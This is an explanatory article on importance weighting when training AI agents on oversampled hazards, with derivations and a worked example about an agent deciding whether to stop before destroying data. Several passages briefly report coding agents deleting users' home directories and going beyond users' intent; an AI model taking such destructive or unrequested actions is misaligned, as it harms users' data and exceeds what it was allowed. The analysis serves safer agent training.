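# How Wrong Importance Weights Bias the Policies of Trained Agents

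## Oversampled hazards and the weights that correct for them

Importance weighting is a statistical correction for training data whose make-up differs from the conditions of use. It weights each example by how common its kind is in use relative to the data. The correction matters for AI agents, which act through tools such as a command line or the controls of a vehicle, because their developers often make dangerous situations far more common in training than they are in use. Weights can correct for this only if someone knows how often those situations occur in use. That frequency is hard to estimate for rare events, and an error of a factor of ten is quite possible. An agent trained with the wrong weights learns to behave well in a world that is more or less dangerous than the one where it works.

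### Why training mixes hold so much danger

Suppose an agent carries out tasks on its users' computers. In one task out of 1,000, it reaches a point where a natural next step, such as clearing a folder or resetting a project to an earlier version, would permanently destroy data. A random sample of 10,000 tasks would contain about ten such moments, which is very little to learn from, and a random sample of 1,000 would have a 37% chance of containing none. The shortage gets worse as training goes on. *CoachNet* (2021), an early method for choosing training scenarios, starts from the observation that hard cases become harder to find among the many that the agent already handles.

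Rare hazards are also hard to measure, because plain random sampling produces few of them. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) gives the relative error of an event rate estimated this way as roughly 1/√(Nμ), where N is the number of simulations and μ is the probability of the event. For an event with probability 0.001, the error is about 32% with 10,000 runs and 10% with 100,000.

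Developers therefore stage dangerous situations or select them from their recordings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a case similar to the invented example. The company had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt data-destroying actions when they encountered edits by the user. During reinforcement learning (training by reward), it therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. OpenAI does not state in the card what share of training these episodes made up or whether it weighted them. In driving research, *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) compares several scores for how critical a recorded scenario, or a single moment in it, is and uses them to decide which data the agent sees more often.

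The hazard is real. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Typically, the model had tried to redefine the variable that names the user's home directory to get a temporary folder, then deleted the home directory by mistake.

Suppose the developers of the invented agent build a training mix in which the dangerous moment occurs in 20% of tasks. Out of 10,000 tasks, 2,000 now give the agent experience with irrecoverable data. But an agent that fits this mix is adapted to a world where one in five tasks risks disaster, so it may, for instance, stop to ask for permission far more often than its users need.

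### The correction

A stratum is a class of situations. We use two strata here, the hazard stratum, where a wrong action does serious harm, and the ordinary stratum, which holds everything else. A stratum's deployment frequency p is its share of the situations the agent meets in use, and its training share q is its share of the training mix. Training multiplies each example's loss (the penalty for a bad action) or reward by its stratum's importance weight, w = p/q.

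To see why this works, fix any policy, that is, any rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and let L be its average loss within a stratum. Summed over the strata, the weighted average over the mix is

Σ q · w · L = Σ q · (p/q) · L

= Σ p · L,

and the last expression is the average loss in deployment. The training share cancels. Since this holds for every policy, the policy with the lowest weighted loss on the mix is also the best one for deployment, sampling noise aside. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, derive the same identity for continuous inputs, with integrals in place of the sums. Vogel, Achab and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization*, treat the case of strata directly.

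In the running example, p = 0.001 and q = 0.2 for the hazard, so its correct weight is 0.001/0.2, or 0.005. The correct weight for the ordinary stratum is 0.999/0.8, or about 1.249. Among 10,000 training tasks, the 2,000 hazards then have a total weight of 10 and the 8,000 ordinary tasks have a total weight of 9,990, which matches their proportions in deployment.

Oversampling the hazards still reduces noise, even though the weights shrink their influence back to that of ten examples, as in a natural sample. The direction of that influence now depends on 2,000 different cases, so its random error is about fourteen times smaller (the square root of 200). The weights also loosen the guarantee on the learned rule only slightly. In the bound that Vogel and colleagues prove, the gap between the learned rule and the best available one grows in proportion to the largest weight, which is only 1.249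 here. That weight would be 100 if the hazard made up one in 100,000 training tasks instead of one in five.

As that last case suggests, every stratum that occurs in deployment has to occur in training, or p/q divides by zero. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) gives the example of a heart-failure data set that includes only men, which no weighting can make resemble the general population. Likewise, if the mix has plenty of endangered folders but no endangered databases, weighting the folders cannot make up for the missing databases.

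The derivation also assumes that hazards in training look like hazards in use, so that L is the same in both. Vogel and colleagues make this assumption part of their setting, which they call stratum shift. Without it, the weight needs another factor that varies by example. The assumption is less likely to hold for staged hazards than for recorded ones, because a simulated user who makes conflicting edits may not edit as people do.

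Developers can apply the correction by keeping every example and multiplying its loss by w, or by resampling, which means drawing examples from the mix with probabilities proportional to w and training on them without weights. On average, the two methods give the same objective. Resampling is noisier because a resampled set of 10,000 tasks contains only about ten hazards, though successive draws pick different ones, while loss weighting uses all 2,000 in every pass. A wrong estimate of p biases both methods in the same way.

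### What changes between training and use

Changing the share of a stratum can mean two different things, depending on what the agent can see.

Under covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes between training and use, but the right answer to each input stays the same. Suppose every folder without a backup is visibly marked, and marked folders appear in 20% of training tasks and 0.1% of real ones. A marked folder calls for the same care in both.

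Target shift, or label shift, is a change in the frequency of hidden outcomes. In Kimura and Hino's formal definition, the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. Suppose that some folders with a backup and some without look alike to the agent. If such a folder is often the only copy in the training mix but hardly ever in deployment, the probability that a backup exists has changed, and the right answer may change too. Dockès and colleagues point out that target shift arises especially often when someone deliberately over-represents a rare class to balance the data, as oversampling a hazard does.

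A real mix will usually contain both kinds, because some hazards give warning signs and others do not. The harm from a wrong weight depends heavily on which kind is more common.

### Measuring the error

Developers know q, or can count it, because they built the mix. Vogel and colleagues show that using the counted share in place of the exact one adds only an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, as long as no stratum is too scarce. Their main method takes the deployment frequency as known, but developers of an agent usually have only an estimate of it, p-hat, and compute their weights from that.

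The weight error, eta, is the weight used for a stratum divided by the correct weight. With p-hat = 0.01, the hazard's weight is 0.05 instead of 0.005, so its eta is 10. With p-hat = 0.0001, the weight is 0.0005 and eta is 0.1. With the wrong weights, the derivation above gives Σ p-hat · L, which is the correct average of L for a world where the hazard has frequency p-hat. Clipping, which replaces weights beyond a limit with that limit, also changes eta, but deliberately.

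Multiplying all the weights by the same constant rescales the loss without moving its minimum, so only the error in the hazard's weight relative to the error in the ordinary weight matters. The relative weight error, kappa, is eta of the hazard stratum divided by eta of the ordinary stratum. The hazard gets too much weight when kappa is above 1 and too little when it is below 1. If the weights are computed from an estimate of the hazard's probability, kappa equals the estimated odds of the hazard divided by its true odds.

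| Basis of the weights | Hazard weight | Ordinary weight | eta, hazard | eta, ordinary | kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True frequency, 0.001 | 0.005 | 1.249 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Estimate of 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.238 | 10 | 0.991 | 10.1 |
| Estimate of 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 1.250 | 0.1 | 1.001 | 0.1 |
| Unweighted training | 1 | 1 | 200 | 0.801 | about 250 |

The bottom row shows unweighted training, where every weight equals 1. This is equivalent to assuming that the hazard is as common in deployment as in the training mix. In this example, that assumption is much further from the truth than either of the bad estimates.

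### How the estimate goes wrong

Chance alone can produce a large error when the log is short. A log of 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of containing no hazards, in which case the estimate and the weight are both zero and all 2,000 hazards are removed from training. It has about a 9% chance of containing exactly one, which makes p-hat 0.01, the tenfold overestimate in the table. The risk of such errors falls fairly quickly as the log grows. In 10,000 tasks the expected number of hazards is ten, and the chance of seeing exactly one, which would give a tenfold underestimate, is below one in 2,000, so an error that large in a long log probably has another cause.

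Misclassified strata are one possible cause of wrong weights. If a classifier recognises every hazard but also flags 0.9% of ordinary tasks, it will report a frequency of almost exactly 0.01, and more data will not correct the error. A developer might also get too low a frequency by counting accidents instead of dangerous situations. If the agent in the logs destroys data in one hazard out of ten, this count gives 0.0001. The two quantities are easy to confuse because so much safety measurement concerns the model's behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), for instance, addresses how often a model will misbehave once it is in use. Such rates change with the model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond its users' intent in coding tasks more readily than GPT-5.5. In a later simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks,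 OpenAI counted roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer who estimated p from such flags would have roughly halved it on switching from Sol to Astra, even though the situations had not changed.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 998,481 actions by agents running on Claude models and found that about 0.8% appeared irreversible. That is some 8,000 actions, so the counting error is only around 1%, but a large sample does not remove other sources of uncertainty. "Irreversible" includes sending an email to a customer, which is rarely disastrous. Claude classified the actions, and for privacy reasons the researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand. They also could not distinguish simulated actions from real ones. Because they sampled individual actions, jobs with many steps count many times,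 and the 0.8% cannot be read as the share of tasks that include an irreversible action.

The estimate also depends on whose logs are used. Sottiaux said that the file deletions occurred most often where users had given the agent full access and were running it without a sandbox to confine it to a safe area. Logs from a company that insists on sandboxes would contain few such situations, so an estimate based on them would be too low for everyone else. The same problem arises in medicine. In *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, Kouw and Loog (2019) show that a simple heart-disease classifier fitted to patients from a hospital in Budapest performs poorly on patients in Long Beach, California, because the two groups differ in age.

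Even a sound estimate can become outdated after release. The user base of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, doubled between January and mid-February 2026. In a separate analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% over the seven months to April. Habits also change with experience. New users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. These figures don't measure p, but it seems likely that people who hand over more valuable work and check less of it expose the agent to more situations where a mistake does serious harm. If the hazard in the running example became twice as common after release, weights that were exactly right at release would then have an eta of 0.5 for it.

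## How a wrong weight changes what the agent decides

Weights computed from an estimate of 0.01 prepare the agent for a world where one situation in 100 is a hazard. The same holds for any positive weights, even ones that no estimate produced: there is always some mix of hazards and ordinary situations for which they are exactly right. To find it, let v be the weight that training actually uses for a stratum, so that v = w · eta. The objective becomes

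Σ q · v · L = Σ q · w · eta · L

= Σ p · eta · L,

which is the average loss in deployment with each stratum's frequency multiplied by its weight error. The products p · eta need not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum turns them into frequencies again without changing the best policy. In the resulting mix, a tilted version of the deployment distribution, the hazard has the frequency

p · kappa / (p · kappa + 1 − p).

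This amounts to multiplying the odds of a hazard by kappa. For example, if a developer rounds the hazard's weight up from 0.005 to 0.01, kappa is 2, and the agent trains for a world where about one in 500 situations has a hazard instead of one in 1,000.

The tilt changes the mix of strata but nothing inside each stratum. Hazards look the same as in the real world, and destroying data does the same harm. A wrong weight therefore matters only if the best policy for the tilted mix differs from the best policy for the real one. Whether they differ depends on what the agent can see.

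### When the agent can see the hazard

Take the case where every folder without a backup carries a visible mark. A policy can then have one rule for marked folders and another for all the rest, and the weighted objective is a sum of two separate terms:

p · eta(hazard) · L(rule for marked folders) + (1 − p) · eta(ordinary) · L(rule for the rest).

Changing the rule for marked folders has no effect on the other term. The best rule for them is whichever makes their own loss smallest, and multiplying that loss by 0.1, 10 or 200 does not change which rule it is. Any positive weights therefore lead to the same optimum, as long as the policy is flexible enough to set the two rules independently. (Small models and short training runs may not manage this.)

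But a short log can easily produce a weight of zero. The term for marked folders then vanishes, and deleting their contents scores as well in training as any other rule.

When an agent acts over many steps, the effect of a wrong weight depends on the agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) studies training schemes that change how often some feature of the environment occurs, such as ice on a road. It shows that if training covers every value of the feature that occurs in use, the best policy stays the same from any point where the history determines that value. If the history leaves the value uncertain, the best policy can change. In the paper's example, a self-driving car practises on many icy roads because ice is difficult. Since the car usually cannot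 see the ice in advance, it may learn to drive slowly even in fair weather.

An agent can sometimes resolve its uncertainty by checking. For example, it might list the available backups before it clears a folder. Once it knows whether the folder is backed up, the wrong weight no longer affects what it does with the folder. But the agent decides whether to check while it is still uncertain, so a wrong weight can distort that decision instead. If it puts too little weight on hazards, it will skip some checks that are worth the time they take.

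### When the strata look alike

Suppose now that a folder without a backup and a folder with one can look the same. Let r(x) be the true probability, in deployment, that a situation with appearance x is a hazard. Training with wrong weights multiplies the odds by kappa for every x, so the agent learns the probability

kappa · r(x) / (kappa · r(x) + 1 − r(x)).

If the true risk is 10%, an agent trained with the tenfold overestimate learns 53%, and one trained with the tenfold underestimate learns 1.1%.

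Gogolashvili (2022), in *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift*, last revised in March 2026, derives the general version. The setting is regression under target shift: a model predicts a hidden outcome y from an input x, and the weights depend on y alone. With correct weights and squared error, the ideal prediction is the average outcome at x. With a weight error eta(y), the ideal prediction becomes

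f_eta(x) = φ(x) / ψ(x),

where φ(x) is the average of y · eta(y) over the outcomes that occur at x in deployment, and ψ(x) is the average of eta(y) over the same outcomes. Gogolashvili calls f_eta the induced regression function. Outcomes with too much weight pull the prediction towards themselves, and the division by ψ makes the weights at each x average to 1. Setting y to 1 for a hazard and 0 for an ordinary situation gives the formula for the learned probability above.

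More data will not remove this error. For kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth curve by penalised least squares, Gogolashvili bounds the distance between the learned function and the best available fit by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the training set grows, with the same exponent as if there were no shift. The second is four times the distance between the best fit to f_eta and the best fit to the correct function, and does not depend on the sample size. The error persists whenever these two best fits differ, because the learned function approaches the best fit to f_eta. The upper bound alone would not show this, since it could be loose.

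A more flexible model doesn't correct for wrong weights under target shift, which is the main difference from covariate shift. Under covariate shift, the same function is optimal with correct or incorrect weights. If a model is too simple to match that function everywhere, the weights affect which inputs it fits best, but this effect disappears as the model becomes more flexible. Under target shift, incorrect weights change which function is optimal, so a more flexible model only fits the wrong function more closely.

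Gogolashvili illustrates the contrast with a small simulation of a cubic relationship, using 200 training points and 200 repetitions. Under covariate shift, a cubic model without weights did about as well as one with the correct weights. Under target shift, leaving out the weights markedly raised the error for both quadratic and cubic models. The simulation is a weak test of the theory because it has a single input and tries only one kind of wrong weight, no weighting at all.

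The effect on decisions is easiest to see with two outcomes. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a classifier should report a hazard when r(x) is above 1/2. With wrong weights, the switch happens where

r(x) = eta-minus / (eta-plus + eta-minus),

with eta-plus the weight error of the hazard stratum and eta-minus that of the ordinary stratum. Dividing top and bottom by eta-minus turns this into 1/(1 + kappa). The threshold falls from 50% to 9% with the tenfold overestimate and rises to 91% with the tenfold underestimate. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the errors, and Gogolashvili notes that this ratio acts like an asymmetry in costs. A classifier with too much weight on hazards makes the same decisions as a correctly weighted one for which a missed hazard is kappa times as bad.

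The learned probability rises steadily with r(x), so the model still ranks situations correctly from least to most dangerous, and the error can be reversed. If the developers later obtain a better estimate of p, they can calculate kappa and divide the learned odds by it, which turns the 53% above back into 10%. Gogolashvili gives the conversion for a model trained without weights and identifies it as a standard use of Bayes' rule. The conversion requires a model that outputs a probability of danger, so it can't be applied to an agent that has only learned which action to take.

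The bias also goes away if the weights improve. *Learning under Target Shift* (Liu and Guo, 2026) analyses weights estimated from labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from deployment, for outcomes on a continuous scale. If the sample used for the weights is large enough, the final predictor learns as fast as in ordinary regression. Otherwise the error in the weights dominates. At one moderate level of smoothness in the paper's theory, the size of the sample for the weights has to grow with the square of the size of the sample for the predictor.

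Two strata need only one number, kappa, instead of a whole curve, so the requirement should be milder here. But a difficulty that Liu and Guo point out still applies. When two outcomes produce nearly indistinguishable inputs, the difference between them almost disappears from the equation their estimator solves. Unlabelled logs are therefore least informative about p when hazards look like ordinary situations, which is also when the agent's decisions depend most on p.

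### The running example in numbers

To quantify the harm from these errors, we also assume that the agent can either carry on or stop and ask. The penalty is 1 for a needless stop, 500 for a destructive act, and 0 for a correct choice. Before each decision, the agent sees a warning signal x, which follows a normal distribution with variance 1. Its mean is 0 in ordinary situations and 2 in hazards.

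Stopping is worthwhile when 500 · r(x) is greater than 1 − r(x), that is, when the risk is above 1 in 501. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a hazard after seeing x are the odds beforehand, p/(1 − p), times the ratio of the two normal densities, which here is exp(2x − 2). Solving for x gives the rule: stop if

x > 1 + ½ · ln((1 − p) / (500 · p)).

*Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing* (Varshney and Varshney, 2008) gives the error rates for this kind of problem, including when the threshold is based on a wrong p. An agent trained with wrong weights uses p-hat in place of p in the formula, and each factor of ten in the odds moves its threshold by ½ · ln 10, or about 1.15. The table shows the results, with regrets calculated from unrounded figures.

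| Weights based on | Stops above | Hazards missed | Ordinary situations stopped | Cost per 1,000 situations | Regret per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True frequency, 0.001 | 1.35 | 26% | 9% | 217 | 0 |
| Estimate of 0.01 | 0.19 | 4% | 42% | 442 | 224 |
| Estimate of 0.0001 | 2.50 | 69% | 0.6% | 352 | 134 |

Even the correctly weighted agent misses a quarter of the hazards. Only one situation in 1,000 is hazardous and the signal is weak, so to catch more hazards the agent would have to stop so often that the stops would do more harm than the saved data is worth.

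With the tenfold overestimate, the agent stops in more than two out of five ordinary situations. It behaves like a correctly weighted agent whose penalty for lost data is about 5,000 instead of 500. With the tenfold underestimate, the agent hardly ever bothers its users, but it goes ahead in more than two thirds of hazardous situations, as if the penalty were only 50.

Developers will not notice either problem if they evaluate the agent with the same wrong weights they used in training. Under the weights based on 0.0001, the under-weighted agent appears to cost 41 per 1,000 situations, but its real cost is 352. The correctly weighted agent appears to cost 102 under the same weights, so the developers would choose the worse agent. Testing on fresh examples from the training mix doesn't help, because the error is in the weights. The over-weighted agent appears to cost more than it does, at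 596 instead of 442.

### Why the two errors cost different amounts

Both estimates are wrong by a factor of ten and move the threshold by almost the same amount, but over-weighting causes a loss of 224, while under-weighting causes a loss of 134.

There is a geometrical way to see that the two need not match. Plot the lowest achievable cost against the frequency of the hazard. The curve starts at zero, rises to a peak and returns to zero, because an agent makes no mistakes if it knows that hazards always or never occur. An agent trained for p-hat has fixed error rates, so its cost is a straight line in the true frequency, and the line touches the curve at p-hat. Varshney and Varshney (2013), in *Optimal Grouping for Group Minimax Hypothesis Testing*, write its height at the true frequency p as

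J(p-hat) + (p − p-hat) · J′(p-hat),

where J is the curve and J′ its slope. The regret is the gap between this line and the curve at p. They identify the gap as a Bregman divergence, a measure of distance that generally depends on the direction in which one measures. For p-hat = 0.01, J is 0.596 and the slope is about 17.2. Moving back by 0.009 to the true frequency gives 0.442 per situation, as in the table.

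Which of the two errors is worse depends on the total possible loss in each stratum. In 1,000 situations there is one hazard on average, so never stopping gives a loss of 500. The other 999 situations are ordinary, so always stopping gives a loss of 999. Since the best policy has a loss of 217, the regret from too little caution can't exceed 283, but the regret from too much can reach 782.

The tenfold errors move the agent's policy part of the way towards these limits. The over-weighted agent also stops when the signal is between 0.19 and 1.35, a range that contains about a third of all ordinary situations. This adds 335 in needless stops and prevents only 111 in damage. The under-weighted agent carries on when the signal is between 1.35 and 2.50, a range that contains 43% of hazards. This adds 217 in damage and saves 83 in stops.

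If a destructive act cost 999, the stakes would be equal, and overestimating the odds by a given factor would cause the same regret as underestimating them by that factor. At a cost of 5,000, the order in the running example reverses, with a regret of about 239 for the tenfold overestimate and about 773 for the tenfold underestimate. Giving hazards more weight when in doubt is therefore bad advice in the running example but good advice if the damage is ten times worse. Telling which case applies requires comparing p times the cost of a destructive act with 1 − p times the cost of a needless stop, and this comparison also depends on p, the quantity in doubt.

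A better signal reduces the regret from both errors. If the mean signal in hazards were 4 instead of 2, with the original costs, the regrets would drop from 224 and 134 to about 28 and 24, because few situations would be ambiguous enough for the weight to change the decision. As the signal improves further, the example approaches the case of the visible mark, where the weight makes no difference.

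### Small errors

Most estimates are wrong by less than a factor of ten, and small errors turn out to be surprisingly cheap. The reason applies to any policy whose losses vary smoothly with its parameters, θ. Write L_h(θ) and L_o(θ) for the average losses in the hazard and ordinary strata, and g_h and g_o for their gradients, which give the direction and rate at which each loss increases. At the best parameters for the true frequency, the gradient of the overall loss is zero:

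p · g_h + (1 − p) · g_o = 0.

The two strata pull the parameters in opposite directions, and at this point their pulls cancel. Now let the estimate be too high by a small amount d, so that p-hat = p + d. This adds d · (g_h − g_o) to the gradient, and the parameters have to move until the gradient is zero again. How quickly the gradient changes as they move is described by the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the overall loss. The movement Δθ therefore satisfies

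H · Δθ + d · (g_h − g_o) = 0,

which gives

Δθ = −H⁻¹ · (g_h − g_o) · d.

So the parameters move in proportion to the error in the frequency. The true loss, however, has its minimum at the point they are leaving, and close to a minimum a loss is nearly flat. The first-order change is zero, and what remains is ½ · Δθᵀ · H · Δθ, or

regret ≈ ½ · d² · (g_h − g_o)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · (g_h − g_o).

Halving a small error therefore cuts the regret to about a quarter. Varshney and Varshney find the same for hypothesis tests, where the loss from a slightly wrong prior grows with the square of the error.

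In the running example, the only parameter is the threshold. Raising it increases the loss in the hazard stratum at a rate of 161 and decreases the loss in the ordinary stratum at a rate of 0.161. The second derivative of the overall loss is 0.322, so the threshold moves by about −500 · d. If the developers overestimate the frequency by 10%, d is 0.0001 and the threshold drops by 0.05. The regret is about 0.4 per 1,000 situations, compared with an unavoidable loss of 217.

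Chance errors are thus a minor problem here if the log is reasonably long. With 10,000 correctly labelled tasks, the typical error in p-hat is 32%, and the formula gives an average regret of about 4 per 1,000 situations. With 100,000 tasks, the average regret is 0.4 per 1,000. Systematic errors, such as those from a classifier that flags too many tasks, cause more regret.

The formula also covers the case where the agent can see the hazard. A flexible policy can then minimise the loss in each stratum separately, so g_h and g_o are both zero at the optimum. Their difference is therefore zero, and the parameters don't move.

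### Where the formula breaks down

The derivation approximates the loss as quadratic around the optimum, which is only reasonable nearby. When the estimate is twice the true frequency, the formula gives a regret of 40 per 1,000 situations, but the actual regret is about 21. For a tenfold overestimate, it gives roughly 3,270 instead of 224. That is more than three times the loss from stopping every time. For a tenfold underestimate, it gives 33 instead of 134. Measuring the error by the logarithm of kappa works better, because the threshold moves in exact proportion to it. This version gives about 215 for both tenfold errors, which is close for the overestimate but far too high for the underestimate.

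The formula fails altogether when the best policy changes in jumps. If the warning signal in the example carries no information, the agent has to treat all situations alike. The loss per 1,000 situations is 500 if it never stops and 999 if it always stops, so it should never stop. Training finds this policy for any estimate of p below 1 in 501. An estimate of 0.0019, almost double the true value, therefore causes no regret, but at 0.0021 the agent stops every time and the regret is 499 per 1,000 situations.

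Jiang and colleagues built a task with this property. The agent passes through up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana, without knowing which is correct. A correct apple earns 3 and a correct banana earns 10. If the apple is correct 70% of the time, choosing it earns 2.1 on average, while choosing the banana earns 3.0. The apple becomes the better choice only when it is correct more than about 77% of the time. So when the true frequency is 70%, an agent trained as if it were 76% still chooses the banana and loses nothing, but an agent trained as if it were 78% chooses the apple and loses 30% of the achievable return.

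Errors about how an environment works can have the same effect. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) describes an agent that earns 10 if it can outrun a treadmill and 1 if it can't. For most treadmill speeds, a slight change doesn't affect the best policy. But if the agent is barely faster than the treadmill, a slight increase in the treadmill's speed changes the best policy completely.

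*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives general conditions for such jumps. A small change in the reward changes the value of the best policy only a little. The best action also changes continuously as long as it is unique for the original reward and for all rewards close to it. But if two actions are tied, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either one the only best action. Choosing at random among the tied actions doesn't prevent the jump. A wrong weight is such a change in the reward, because it alters the average reward that training assigns to an action when the agent can't tell which stratum it is in.

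In the running example the agent also switches abruptly between carrying on and stopping, but at a different value of kappa for each value of the signal. Because the signal varies continuously, a small error changes the decision in only a few situations, where the two options are almost equally good. The average loss therefore rises smoothly with the error. If the signal were a warning light that is either on or off, the loss would rise in steps.

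Even when the policy jumps, there is a limit to the harm. In the world it was trained for, the agent's policy is at least as good as the policy that is best for the real world. It can only be worse in the real world because the frequencies differ. It follows that

regret ≤ |p-hat − p| · |D(trained policy) − D(best policy)|,

where D is a policy's average loss in hazards minus its average loss in ordinary situations. This needs no smoothness, but the guarantee is weaker, because halving the error only halves the bound. Without a useful signal, D is 500 for never stopping and −1 for always stopping. The smallest overestimate that makes the agent switch is just under 0.001, so the bound at that point is 0.499 per situation, exactly the regret that occurs.

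Training can also smooth out the jumps. Xu proves that entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for keeping the choice of action somewhat random, restores continuity. As two actions swap rank, the agent gradually shifts probability from one to the other. But it sometimes takes the worse action even when the weights are correct, and in a hazardous situation that can mean deleting the only copy of someone's files.

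## When model capacity and training length hide the error

The regrets in the running example are for agents that minimise their weighted loss exactly and have unlimited data. A real network learns from a finite training set in a limited number of steps, usually with some regularisation to keep it from fitting the data too closely. These details determine how much a weight error changes the agent's behaviour. Sometimes the weights have almost no effect on behaviour, whether they are correct or not.

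### Small models

A small model often can't be right in every case, and the weights determine where it goes wrong. Suppose the agent in the marked-folders example has a single level of caution, c, for all folders. The right level is 1 for marked folders and 0 for the others, and the loss is the squared distance from it. The average loss is lowest when c equals the hazard's frequency in the tilted mix, which is 0.001 with the correct weights, 0.01 with the tenfold overestimate and 0.2 without weights. The agent can see the mark but can't vary its caution in response, so a wrong weight changes how it treats every folder.

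*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo and Truong, 2025) shows the same effect on two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. Logistic regression draws a straight line between classes, and no straight line separates the crescents. When one class had ten times the weight of the other, the line moved to classify more of that class correctly and misclassified more of the other. The difference remained after 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. A small neural network, which could bend its boundary between the crescents, eventually separated them under every weighting.

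### Flexible models under covariate shift

Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, analyse the step from small to flexible models for kernel ridge regression. With unlimited data, weighted training finds the function closest to the true one among those the model can represent. "Closest" means closest on average, and the weights determine which inputs count most in that average. Their bound has the form

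error ≤ √G · A(n) + B,

where A(n) shrinks as the number of examples n grows. B is the distance between the best approximation under the weights used and the best one under the correct weights.

More data does not reduce B, but more capacity can. B is zero if the model can represent the true function exactly or approximate any function arbitrarily closely.

The factor G measures how much the weights underrepresent some part of the deployment distribution. If the ratio of an input's true frequency to its frequency in the tilted mix has an upper limit, G can be set to that limit. For visible hazards, the tenfold underestimate gives a G of 10, so √G is about 3.2. The tenfold overestimate gives a G of about 1.01. A weight of zero makes the ratio infinite, so this method gives no guarantee in that case.

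In a simulation with a single input, a flexible model fitted a smooth curve slightly better without weights than with them, but the correct weights helped when the curve was almost a step. The model used a Gaussian kernel, which can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range if it has enough data. Even a model this flexible can therefore depend on its weights when data is limited.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a stronger result for models with a fixed number of parameters. A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true distribution of answers for every input. In that case, ordinary maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable and uses no weights, is as good as any method in the worst case, up to a constant factor.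 Its excess loss in deployment is of order

Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n.

I_S describes how precisely the training inputs determine the parameters, and I_T describes how much parameter errors hurt performance in deployment. The corresponding bound for weighted training is never smaller than the unweighted one, and *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) also notes that stronger weighting can increase variance.

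When the model is misspecified, however, Ge and colleagues show that unweighted training can converge to the wrong answer even when weighted training does not. They also construct a case in which no method beats weighting by more than a constant factor.

They suggest that modern models are so expressive that they are approximately well specified. But their theorem doesn't establish this for large networks. It requires sufficiently many examples and an invertible I_S, and a network with more parameters than examples will generally not meet these conditions. The theorem also covers only covariate shift, not target shift.

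### Networks that fit every example

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) report a result for deep networks that this theory does not explain. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 small images of each, with weight ratios between the classes from 256:1 to 1:256. The most extreme ratios are about as large as the relative weight error of 250 that unweighted training has in the running example.

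Early in training, the networks favoured the class with the larger weight. The effect then faded, and after 1,000 epochs the share of images classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a given test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% figure is a little inflated, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote of nine networks for each weighting, and votes vary less than single networks. Even so, the comparison makes a large effect of the weights unlikely.

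They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing. With the more extreme weights, its answers took over 100 epochs to settle, but developers typically fine-tuned BERT for only three or four.

Regularising with an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved part of the importance weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. A deeper network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, still responded to the importance weights after 1,000 epochs. It stopped responding when the researchers removed the normalisation, and they could not say exactly why.

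Vo and Truong repeated the cat-and-dog test in 2025 with weight ratios from 1:128 to 128:1 and three random seeds per setting. By around epoch 230, the differently weighted networks classified the same share of images as dogs. An L2 penalty restored some of the weights' effect when the training set was balanced, but when one class was scarce, weights failed to correct the imbalance with or without the penalty. We can learn little from a further test on covariate shift, because even the network trained without any shift was right only about half the time when choosing between two classes. The study supports the 2019 finding, but its images and architecture are similar to the original ones.

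### Why the weights fade

A model with two training examples shows the mechanism. Put a hazard at x = 1 and an ordinary situation at x = −1, and let the model compute the score a · x + b, where a positive score means "hazard". With weights v_h and v_o and an exponential loss, training minimises

v_h · exp(−a − b) + v_o · exp(−a + b).

For any fixed a, the best b is ½ · ln(v_h / v_o). The model switches from one answer to the other where the score is zero, at

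x = −ln(v_h / v_o) / (2a).

With a ratio of 256:1 and a = 5, the boundary lies at −0.55, well towards the ordinary example. But both examples are now on the correct side, and raising a always reduces the loss further, so a keeps growing during training. At a = 50, the boundary is at −0.055. As a grows, the boundary approaches zero, the point halfway between the examples, whatever the weights are.

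When the two kinds of situation overlap, as the warning signals in the running example do, the added penalty for mistakes eventually outweighs the benefit of increasing a. With unlimited data, the best a is then 1, and a tenfold weight error permanently shifts the boundary by the same 1.15 as before.

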